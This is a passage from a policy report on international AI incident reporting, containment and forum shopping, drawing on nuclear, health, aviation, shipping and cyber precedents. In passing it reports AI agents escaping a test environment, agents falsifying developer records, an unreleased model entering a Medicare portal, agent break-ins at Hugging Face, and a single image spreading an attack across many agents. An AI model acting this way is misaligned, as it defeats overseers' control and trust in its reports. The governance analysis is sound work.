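Uniform rules would let a company file one report in one format, let officials add up cases from different countries, and prevent companies from gaining by choosing the country with the weakest definition of an incident. But governments differ in how much risk they accept and how many staff they can spare, and some distrust each other. Negotiating one set of rules could take years.

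In its recommendations from Athens, The Future Society favours interoperability over uniformity. China shows why this is attractive. TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, has adopted a four-stage framework for AI emergencies, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chinese authorities already use the same stages for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. They are unlikely to abandon a familiar system, but they could agree on how its stages correspond to alerts or escalations elsewhere.

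Compatible systems have one serious limit, which is that they do not help when no law requires a report. If California does not require a developer to report stolen weights, it does not matter how well California's form matches the EU's. The best arrangement is probably a very short list of uniform duties, with compatible national rules for everything else. The three immediate dangers in the flowchart are good candidates for the list, because people can recognise them without agreeing on how bad a harm is. Governments would still have to agree on which models are dangerous enough for the duties to apply.

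### Who may see a report?

Sharing incident information widely protects more people. If a flaw in one company's model also exists in others, every developer and many governments need to know about it. Incidents are also hard to keep secret. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* notes that by the third day, employees may be talking, users may have noticed unexplained restrictions, and journalists and foreign governments may be drawing their own conclusions.

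The argument for confidentiality is strongest before a flaw is fixed, because attackers could learn how to exploit it from a detailed warning. Companies also fear losing trade secrets and giving evidence to people who might sue them. Competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law, so the Athens recommendations include a safe harbour for sharing safety-critical information.

In cybersecurity, information sharing and analysis centres collect reports from many companies and pass on the lessons without naming the companies. The Athens recommendations include similar centres for AI. Anonymity would be weaker for companies that train frontier models, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which one an account describes. It would work better for the thousands of firms that build apps on those models.

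A general warning can go out before these questions are answered. In the Medicare case, one could have gone out on the first day, before anyone had decided who could see the details.

### Should reporting protect a company from penalties?

Even when reporting is mandatory, companies that fear fines and lawsuits may file the least informative report the law allows. But voluntary systems tend to miss serious harms, and it would be unfair to victims if a company could escape liability for carelessness by filing a report. The Athens participants found no single answer adequate.

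The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to report near misses and other early warnings through voluntary channels, and warns that overly broad mandatory reporting triggers could discourage companies from sharing them. The Athens recommendations take much the same approach. Voluntary reporting makes sense for the many small anomalies that turn up in testing, but less sense for the most alarming near misses, such as agents escaping from a test environment, because a company could then withhold the events that outsiders most need to know about.

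As a workable compromise, authorities could agree not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company that filed it, while remaining free to penalise the company for conduct they learned about in other ways. The company would lose this protection if it reported late or left out important facts. OpenAI's late and inaccurate email to Australia would probably not have qualified.

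Sharing reports across borders creates a problem that national systems do not have. If the EU promises not to use a report against a company and then passes it to another country, that promise does not bind prosecutors there. Members would have to agree to limit how they use each other's reports. Otherwise, companies would write every report with the harshest member's prosecutors in mind.

Employees also need protection, because they may know about an incident their company has decided not to report. The Athens recommendations would void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop staff from telling the authorities about AI hazards.

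### Who may order containment?

A developer can contain a model without shutting it down by switching off a single function, limiting how often each customer uses it, or suspending it in particular settings such as hospitals. These steps are easier to reverse than a shutdown, so governments may be more willing to let foreigners ask for them.

An international body with the power to give orders could act for countries like D, whose own orders do not reach the developer. But it would need the consent of the countries where developers are based, which have the most to lose from its decisions. It could also make a serious mistake, since a model that gives wrong doses in one app may be helping doctors elsewhere.

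The developer's home government can already give effective orders, but it may have little reason to if most of the harm falls abroad. A reasonable compromise would give the harmed country a right to request an order and leave the decision to the home government. The home government would have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps six hours, and give reasons if it refused. The harmed country could still block the app locally while it waited.

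Some incidents will spread too quickly for governments to coordinate a response, which takes hours or days. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which a single malicious image could compromise up to a million connected AI agents, each passing the attack to its neighbours. Containment would then depend on automatic measures that companies had prepared beforehand. The Athens recommendations compare these to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too sharply. Companies could state in advance what would trigger these measures, much as they would under Mengesha's proposed registry of planned responses.

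Automatic halts carry risks. An attacker who learns the threshold could trigger a shutdown, and a false alarm could cut off a service that hospitals rely on. The company would also want to restart quickly, while the countries where people were hurt might first want proof that the repair works. An agreement therefore has to specify who may restart a model as well as who may stop it.

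## How well have international warning systems worked in other fields?

International warning systems in other fields have generally worked when people outside the responsible country could detect the event themselves. When one government or company held the evidence, warnings came late or not at all. AI is closer to the second case because the developer usually holds most of the records.

The closest precedents cover nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, air crashes and computer attacks. None of them fines a state for staying silent.

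| System | What triggers a notice | How fast | Who receives it | If a state stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: 1986 Convention on Early Notification | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another state | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No penalty; another party can start a dispute, unless the state has opted out |
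| Health: International Health Regulations | An event that meets two of four criteria, or any case of a few listed diseases such as smallpox | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | The World Health Organization (WHO) | No penalty; WHO can use other sources and ask the state to confirm |
| Aviation: Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention | An accident or serious incident | With a minimum of delay | The aircraft's countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture; for larger aircraft, also the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | No penalty, though other states can apply pressure |
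| Cybersecurity: response teams and the Budapest Convention's contact network | No general duty to warn; teams share by choice and police ask for help | No deadline for warnings; police contacts must be reachable at all hours | Other teams, or police abroad | Nothing |

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Other countries found out on Monday, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity they could not explain. According to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, the plant sent about 800 people away before weather data and readings elsewhere showed that the radioactive material had blown in from the east. Time reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. Moscow admitted the accident in a four-sentence statement at 9 pm, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

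Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention five months after the Chernobyl accident. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident at once, then send details such as the cause, the weather and the likely spread of radioactive material. Every member must have a contact point available at all times, and the IAEA keeps a list of them. No such list exists for AI, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours.

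The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report a release only if it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", and the state where the accident happened is the first to judge that. Below this threshold, Article 3 allows but does not require notification. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may refuse both when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the convention's entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

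The hardest test was the Fukushima accident in Japan. According to the IAEA (2011), the earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The agency's own seismic centre alerted its emergency staff, who activated their response system at 06:42. They reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21 and posted a first message to other governments at 08:06, two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake. The contact list worked, but the IAEA raised the alarm rather than Japan.

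The IAEA found it harder to get good information. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo on 17 March and pressed the government for transparency and timely reports, and the agency stationed liaison officers there to improve communication with the Japanese regulator. The IAEA did not receive radiation measurements from another member state through official channels until 22 March. Amano later said the existing arrangements reflected "the realities of the 1980s", according to the Red Deer Advocate's *UN nuclear chief calls for revamped international emergency response*. Japan also supplied its information under the voluntary Article 3, even though this was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl, so it is unclear when the mandatory rule would apply.

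In the autumn of 2017, a state apparently stayed silent about a radioactive release. Monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally present in air. The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region about it, and none reported an event that could explain it. *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator ASN, pointed out that the 1986 convention required the country of origin to report the release. That country could have argued that the levels abroad were too low to matter for safety, since France itself saw no risk to its population. But Russia, the main suspect, denied that any incident had occurred.

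European regulators located the probable source between the Volga and the Urals. ENSREG, their joint group, reports in its account *2017* that they asked to take measurements on site but did not get permission. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met twice and reached no joint conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia's weather service had meanwhile recorded raised levels at two posts within 100 km of Mayak, a plant in the Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel.

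Scientists abroad then traced the material to its probable source. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared air filters that a station in Vienna had used before, during and after the release. Ruthenium has several stable isotopes, and a reactor produces them in different proportions than nature does. In the filter from the days of the release, 65–90% of the ruthenium came from a reactor, and its isotope proportions matched those in spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. The team concluded that the release probably happened during reprocessing, most likely at Mayak.

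This work is impressive, but it took until 2020 and could not show what had gone wrong inside the plant. Outside monitoring can at least partly replace a missing warning, but not an investigation with access to the site.

### Disease outbreaks

China's late disclosure of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003 exposed the weakness of the older health rules, and governments revised them in 2005. Under the current International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours if it judges that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The 24 hours start when the state finishes its assessment, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The state must also maintain a 24-hour communication system, according to Vision IAS's *International Health Regulations (IHR) Amendments*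 (2025), a summary by an Indian exam-coaching company.

WHO can follow up news reports and other informal sources without waiting for the state to report, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO learned of COVID-19 this way on 31 December 2019, when its office in China picked up a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

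China's delays were only part of the failure. A faster first notice might have saved many lives, but it would not have made the recipients act on it. After the declaration, every government knew about the danger, but many did little for weeks. National responses then diverged, according to Chatham House, from voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantine in China. It cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide.

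*The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, 2025) observes that states long showed little interest in revising the rules, despite repeated criticism that they were ineffective. After the pandemic, governments submitted more than 300 proposals, and developing countries sought guarantees on financing and fair access to medical products. On 1 June 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments create a new category of "pandemic emergency" and require each country to designate a national authority for the regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries comply, but it has no power to punish them.

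An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is now testing the revised rules. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), German authorities notified WHO on 13 July of a confirmed case in an American humanitarian worker evacuated from Congo. By 15 July, Congo had reported 2,124 confirmed cases and 828 deaths. WHO was receiving reports, but the epidemic continued. In late November, WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research, which a notification system cannot provide.

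### When silence pays

A government that reports an outbreak promptly may lose trade and tourism because of it. South Africa learned this in November 2021, after its scientists identified the COVID-19 variant later named Omicron:

- **24 November:** South Africa reported the variant to WHO.
- **25 November:** Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring or nearby countries.
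- **26 November:** WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern. The United States and EU members announced restrictions of their own.
- **30 November:** Dutch officials disclosed that samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November contained Omicron.
- **15 December:** Britain lifted its restrictions, because the variant was already spreading widely there.

South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing. The complaint was fair, since the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Under the health regulations, states must avoid unnecessary travel restrictions and justify the ones they impose, but there is no penalty for breaking these rules either.

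A simple comparison shows when a government would gain by hiding an event. Let R be its losses from restrictions, S the extra loss it suffers if others discover the concealment, and q the chance that they do. If discovery brings the same restrictions as an early report, silence is cheaper on average when

q(R + S) < R

Suppose R is $100 million and S is $50 million. Silence then has a lower expected cost than reporting if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. If concealment carries no extra cost, S is zero and silence has the lower expected cost unless discovery is certain. Other countries could change this by compensating states that report early. With S at $50 million, a payment of $60 million would reduce the cost of reporting to $40 million, and silence would have the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery were below about 27%. The comparison leaves out the harm that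 delay does at home and the value of foreign help, which both favour reporting.

South Africa reported the Omicron variant anyway. Its scientists had a strong tradition of openness, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also sequenced the variant, so nobody could have hidden it for long. The Soviet government probably had more hope of concealing the Chernobyl accident in 1986, at least until radioactive fallout reached Sweden.

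With AI, the losses from reporting would usually fall on a country other than the one that reports. Governments closed their borders to South Africa because travellers might carry the virus, but nobody would restrict D's trade because a foreign app had poisoned children there. The firm in C and the developer in A would bear the losses. Countries that suffer AI harm can therefore report it fairly freely, while the countries where the companies are based have more reason to keep quiet.

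### Air crashes

Annex 13 brings together the countries that hold different parts of the evidence. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture can each send a representative. The investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within a year. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

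The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show both the value and the limits of international warnings in aviation. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to change their instructions to pilots, and Indonesia published a preliminary report in November. But the planes kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people.

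China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU did so on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing is based, followed on 13 March. Investigators had shared the evidence from the first crash promptly, but Boeing understood the software best, and its home regulator had accepted a remedy that did not fix the software. Other countries could protect themselves by closing their airspace, which keeps out an airliner much more effectively than blocking a website keeps out an AI model.

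Annex 13 works worst when the country in charge of an investigation is also responsible for the crash. On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, and more than six months passed before specialists in France could read the flight recorders. An AI developer that investigates its own agents has a similar conflict of interest.

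Some countries avoid this conflict at home by separating investigation from regulation. Wei and Heim point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate. They also describe a confidential reporting system for aviation workers that NASA runs for the regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines and can keep the workers who file reports anonymous, which has helped to win their trust. The nuclear industry likewise separates emergency response from learning about past incidents. Besides its emergency channel, the IAEA has three incident reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, according to a longer version of Wei and Heim's paper.

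### Computer attacks

Cybersecurity teams have built an international network largely without treaties. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled much of the early internet. In 1990, a small group of mostly American teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has several hundred members around the world. Existing members must vouch for new teams. Members share warnings because they trust each other and expect to need help themselves. They mark each message with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may pass it on.

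The police contact network under the Budapest Convention can quickly get a company to preserve data, but obtaining the data takes much longer. In 2014, the convention's committee found that formal requests for evidence typically took six to 24 months. The network would be useful for tracing stolen model weights, but it has no duty to warn other countries and was not meant to stop an attack in progress.

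WannaCry, a ransomware program that locked computers' files and demanded payment, tested the informal arrangements in May 2017. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain, it disrupted over a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts and cost the service £92 million. Chatham House judges that companies and officials shared information quickly and effectively through informal connections. However, some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice did not reach them early enough.

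An independent researcher stopped the spread that same evening by registering a web address that the program checked before it infected a computer. This was partly luck, because the program's makers had in effect built in an off switch that anyone could use. A thief running a copied AI model is unlikely to include such a switch.

Organisations had also had an earlier warning. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, two months before the attack, but many had not installed it. The episode fits the economics of public goods, because one person's work stopped the attack for everyone, while each hospital's safety depended on its own updates.

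Chatham House says international reform was lacking after the attack because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. That may be right, but a body with jurisdiction might not have ended the attack sooner. It could have done more beforehand, by checking whether hospitals had installed the patch.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A reactor has a fixed location and a known operator, so once scientists had traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, they had very few facilities to consider. A stolen model can run in several countries on machines rented under a false name. Country F may not know that a copy is on its territory, so it may have nothing to report.

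The evidence also differs between fields. Investigators can examine the isotopes in fallout, the genome of a virus, and usually an airliner's flight recorders, which are built to survive a crash. AI agents that break into computers may leave traces in the victim's logs, as they did at Hugging Face, so cybersecurity is the best guide to these cases. The dosage app leaves only an answer on a parent's phone and a record at the firm. Developers' records are also less trustworthy than a flight recorder because agents can falsify them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

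AI failures are in one respect easier to investigate than air crashes, because investigators can try to reproduce them. A developer that has kept the old version of a model can ask it the same question thousands of times. Officials in D could run similar tests on the faulty app while it was still running, without the firm's permission. Regular tests of popular apps in many languages would be the nearest equivalent to Europe's radiation monitors, but they would miss models that companies use only internally, including those behind the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

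The nuclear treaty offers a precedent for helping countries that cannot run such tests alone. A state that has no nuclear activities but borders a state with a nuclear program outside the treaty can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a suitable monitoring system. Countries without AI developers could get similar help to test foreign models in their own languages.

### Did wide membership come first?

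The four systems differ too much to isolate the effect of any one feature, but independent detection has the best record. It exposed Chernobyl and the ruthenium release, and it made Omicron almost impossible to hide. Contact points set up before the emergency also helped. The IAEA used them to contact Japan within about 95 minutes of the earthquake. Strict deadlines have a weaker record. China missed one in January 2020 without formal consequence, and cybersecurity teams often share warnings quickly without one.

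Membership grew in different ways. FIRST started small and expanded as more teams found it useful. The nuclear convention needed only three states to take effect and did so in October 1986, six months after Chernobyl. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. States joined it mostly because of one disaster, long before Fukushima seriously tested it. The health and aviation rules had wide membership from the start because they belong to organisations that nearly every country had already joined or went on to join.

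Wide membership did not guarantee good performance. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) counts 196 states bound by the health rules, and China was already one of them in 2019. Russia was a party to the nuclear convention in 2017. An AI warning system could therefore start with the countries willing to test models and respond to alerts at any hour, and add others as it proves useful. It would still need a way to learn about harm in countries that had not joined, just as Sweden's instruments detected an accident that the Soviet Union had not reported.

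## What could prevent forum shopping?

A warning can alert a country to harm from an AI system, but it cannot stop the company from arranging its business to avoid that country's law. To prevent that, governments have to attach duties to something the company doesn't want to give up, such as its customers or suppliers. Large laboratories are fairly easy to bind this way because they have a lot to lose, but small offshore services don't, so governments mostly have to work through the bigger companies that serve them.

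### Duties tied to market access

The simplest approach is to regulate everyone who sells in a country, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act does this, so a company gains little by moving its headquarters out of the EU. This approach relies on the profit a company would lose by leaving the market, which was enough to keep the hypothetical large laboratory there but not the small image service.

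Even a company that stays may keep some activities beyond the law's reach, such as by using a model only internally or switching off a harmful function only where it is illegal. A government could respond by making market access depend on a company's conduct worldwide. For example, Britain could have refused to allow Grok until xAI stopped it from undressing people in images anywhere in the world. A government with a large market could probably get companies to comply, but it would be setting rules for people in other countries.

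### How ports deal with unsafe ships

Shipping has the longest experience of using access to control foreign companies. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an oil tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil, according to Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*. The oil reached French beaches, but Liberia was responsible for the ship's safety. European authorities had been about to start joint checks on crews' working conditions, but after the public outcry they agreed on a broader scheme, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), according to the MoU's own history. Under it, fourteen countries began to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in 1982. It now has 27 members, with Russia suspended.

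Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. They can order repairs, detain a ship until it is safe to sail, and ban the worst ships from the region's ports. The results go into a shared database, and each flag's place on a white, grey or black list depends on its ships' inspections and detentions over three years. A ship's risk rating depends partly on its flag's record, and members have promised to inspect every ship in the highest priority class (Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*). An owner who picks a lax flag to avoid scrutiny may therefore face more inspections.

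The agreement addresses forum shopping in two ways. Inspectors must give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined a convention, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1996), so a country's ships gain no advantage in these ports if it stays out. The preamble, in the version published by the Paris MoU (2019), also mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. If Rotterdam inspected ships strictly and Antwerp did not, some owners would unload in Antwerp.

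The table's 2025 figures come from IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* and the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026).

| Region | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Canada (Paris MoU) | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
| Asia-Pacific (Tokyo MOU) | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.53% |
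| United States | 8,999 | 77 | 0.85% |

Inspectors found at least one fault in about 60% of the European inspections and 65% in Asia and the Pacific. The Paris MoU also banned 19 ships, more than in other recent years, according to its annual press release (Paris MoU, 2026). These figures show that inspectors are active, but not how many accidents they prevented. A low detention rate could mean that owners repair their ships before arriving, that better ships visit the region, or that inspectors are lenient.

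Differences between flags are more informative. In the Asia-Pacific region, about 32% of inspections of Gambian-flagged ships ended in detention, nine times the regional average. The Tokyo MOU shows that rivals can cooperate on ship inspections. Its members include China, Japan, Russia and Australia. Its database is in Moscow, although the link to the European database is suspended.

*Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises port state control as reactive and limited in jurisdiction. Inspectors can detain a ship, but they can't stop a registry from giving it a flag or its owner from switching registries afterwards. They also can't inspect a ship that avoids their ports. These limits matter most for the "shadow fleets" that carry oil for Russia, Iran and North Korea in defiance of sanctions.

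An AI regulator could copy much of this system. It could test any chatbot its residents use, whatever country the developer is in, and share the results so that other regulators don't have to repeat the tests. It would run more tests on systems from developers with bad track records. But a ship's inspector can walk into the engine room, whereas someone testing a chatbot from outside sees only its answers, so the regulator would also need the developer's internal records. It could demand these as a condition of market access. Detention is also harder to copy, since a ship without clearance stays at the quay, but people can still reach a blocked app through a VPN.

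### Regulating the developer as a whole

A laboratory that wants to keep its customers can still move a single model or activity out of a law's reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose making this less useful by placing duties on the company and all its risky activities, including security, internal use of models and the vetting of staff. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

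Most current laws set their thresholds by the computing power used to train a single model. Developers can easily avoid such a threshold by dividing their computing power among several models. If a laboratory trains three models with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations each, it uses 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but no model crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶, so SB 53 may not apply to the laboratory. A threshold based on total spending would cover the laboratory however it divided the work.

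Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that nobody has settled what counts as training. A legislature would have to decide whether computing power counts if it is used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a run that failed halfway. If two states decide differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. A threshold can also miss capable small models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which in 2024 did better at mathematics and programming than many much larger ones.

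Laws could instead apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Under the company-wide approach, a developer might have to regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or deploying, so it would gain nothing by calling a new model an update of an old one.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already hold owners responsible, in some cases, for a company they control, and that banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one. A sudden split would also be conspicuous, since the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. This argument is convincing within one country, but common control would be harder to prove if a subsidiary's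 accounts were in a country that refused to hand them over.

The proposal concerns American law, and a size threshold alone does not give a country power over a foreign company. Australia, for example, would have to combine the threshold with market access, by requiring any developer that sells in Australia and spends over $1 billion worldwide to report incidents involving any of its models. This rule would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that got into the Medicare portal.

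A spending threshold would not cover a nudification site, which spends far too little. It would also fail if dangerous capabilities became cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they have no "very good answer" for serious risks from systems behind the frontier. They suggest large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without intensive cooperation between countries.

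### Minimum standards and mutual recognition

Companies have less reason to choose between countries that all require the same minimum. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI and found four duties in all of them: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks.

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's checks. Suppose a small medical-app firm would earn $1 million in each country before compliance costs, but complying costs $2 million per country. The firm would stay out of all of them. If five countries accept a single assessment, it pays $2 million once and earns $5 million, so it has a good reason to comply. Mutual recognition therefore mainly helps honest companies that would otherwise leave because of duplicated paperwork.

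Recognizing another jurisdiction's assessments works only where the rules cover the same things. CSIS notes that the EU's rules include risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American bills leave out, so a Californian assessment could replace only part of a European one. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, while California leaves them optional. If Illinois accepted Californian assessments in full, developers could avoid the audits by choosing California, which would be a new form of forum shopping. Port states avoid this problem by accepting a ship's certificates while keeping the right to inspect the ship.

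An agreed minimum may also be weak. According to CSIS, the strictest American bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement, although it would be one of the most useful in an emergency.

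### Pressure on lenient states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on governments instead of companies. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now sets standards for more than 200 jurisdictions. Experts from other countries evaluate each jurisdiction's laws and how well those laws work, and the FATF publishes the results. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It puts the worst on a "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea for years, and calls on other countries to protect themselves against those listed.

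The FATF can't impose fines, but its lists work because banks in other countries look more closely at payments to and from a listed country, which makes business there slower and more expensive. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Governments respond to this pressure, but more in their laws than in practice. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but it found much weaker results in practice. Critics say that the lists have fallen mostly on poorer countries, and that some governments have used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities. An AI list could similarly produce many incident laws but few staff to respond to incidents. It would be better to measure conduct,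 such as whether a government replies in time when another country urgently asks it to stop a harmful service.

RUSI wants the FATF to evaluate ship registries as well, because public exposure gives governments a reason to reform. But its evidence shows how hard it is to close every registry to expelled ships. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019, but smaller registries keep accepting ships that others expel. Tankers belonging to a Russian state company quickly got flags from Gabon after Liberia removed them. A private firm in the United Arab Emirates ran Gabon's registry. Cameroon's registry grew by 126% in a year, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African ship registries*.

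Pressure can also drive ships to registers over which foreign governments have little influence. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* reports that it pushed part of the shadow fleet onto Russia's own register. Other ships falsely claim a flag. About 285 tankers were broadcasting a fraudulent or unknown registry at the end of 2025, almost 45% more than a year earlier (Naftemporiki's *False flags and fraudulent registries on the rise*). In early 2026 ships changed flags 26% less often than in the previous quarter, but The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* attributes this partly to ships settling into false identities. A regulator that counted only how often AI services moved between countries could likewise mistake better concealment for success.

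### Control through suppliers

An offshore service may have no office or bank account that a regulator can reach, but it usually has suppliers. Most of the nudification sites that Indicator examined, for example, seemed to use Amazon or Cloudflare. A government could require suppliers to drop a service once an authority confirms it is illegal. Cloud providers can stop hosting it, app stores can remove it, payment firms can refuse its customers' cards, and chip suppliers can refuse to sell to it or its host.

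Each of these controls has a gap. App stores don't control websites, and card companies don't control cryptocurrency, which many nudification sites already use. A site that loses its host can look for another in a country with no such duty, though it may pay more for worse service. Chip controls matter mainly for training large models, since small image models run on ordinary hardware. Their effect on large models is also limited. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model in January 2025 that performed nearly as well as the leading models, despite American restrictions on advanced chips.

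Shipping again has a close parallel. Tankers need insurance, so Britain asks suspicious ships passing through the English Channel to show they have it. By July 2025, it had challenged 343 ships. RUSI considers this effective for ships that depend on European ports. But Ro Marine, a sham insurer in Norway, issued insurance documents with no money behind them. AI services could similarly hide behind resellers that rent servers in their own names, so a cloud provider would have to know who its customers' customers are.

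California's SB 1047, which did not become law, would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, whereas the state's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. Suppliers may resist duties like those in SB 1047 because they would have to judge cases they know little about. They would also be tempted to cut off anyone who attracted a complaint, so the rules would need a way to quickly restore services that were wrongly accused.

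### The American order of June 2026

A developer's home government can act much faster than any of these mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government sent the company a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

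The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. Outsiders could not check either account, because the government did not publish the order or its reasons.

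The order's legal basis was export control, which normally restricts goods and technology sent abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

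According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has often sent private letters like this one to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, but never one this broad. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

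On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards.

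The episode shows that a home government can stop a hosted model everywhere at once. Geoblocking could not avoid the shutdown, because the order applied to people by nationality. Moving the servers would not have helped either. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting American services on French soil might give France some bargaining power but would not prevent a shutdown. When a foreign app poisons children in country D, the country needs a government with this power to use it.

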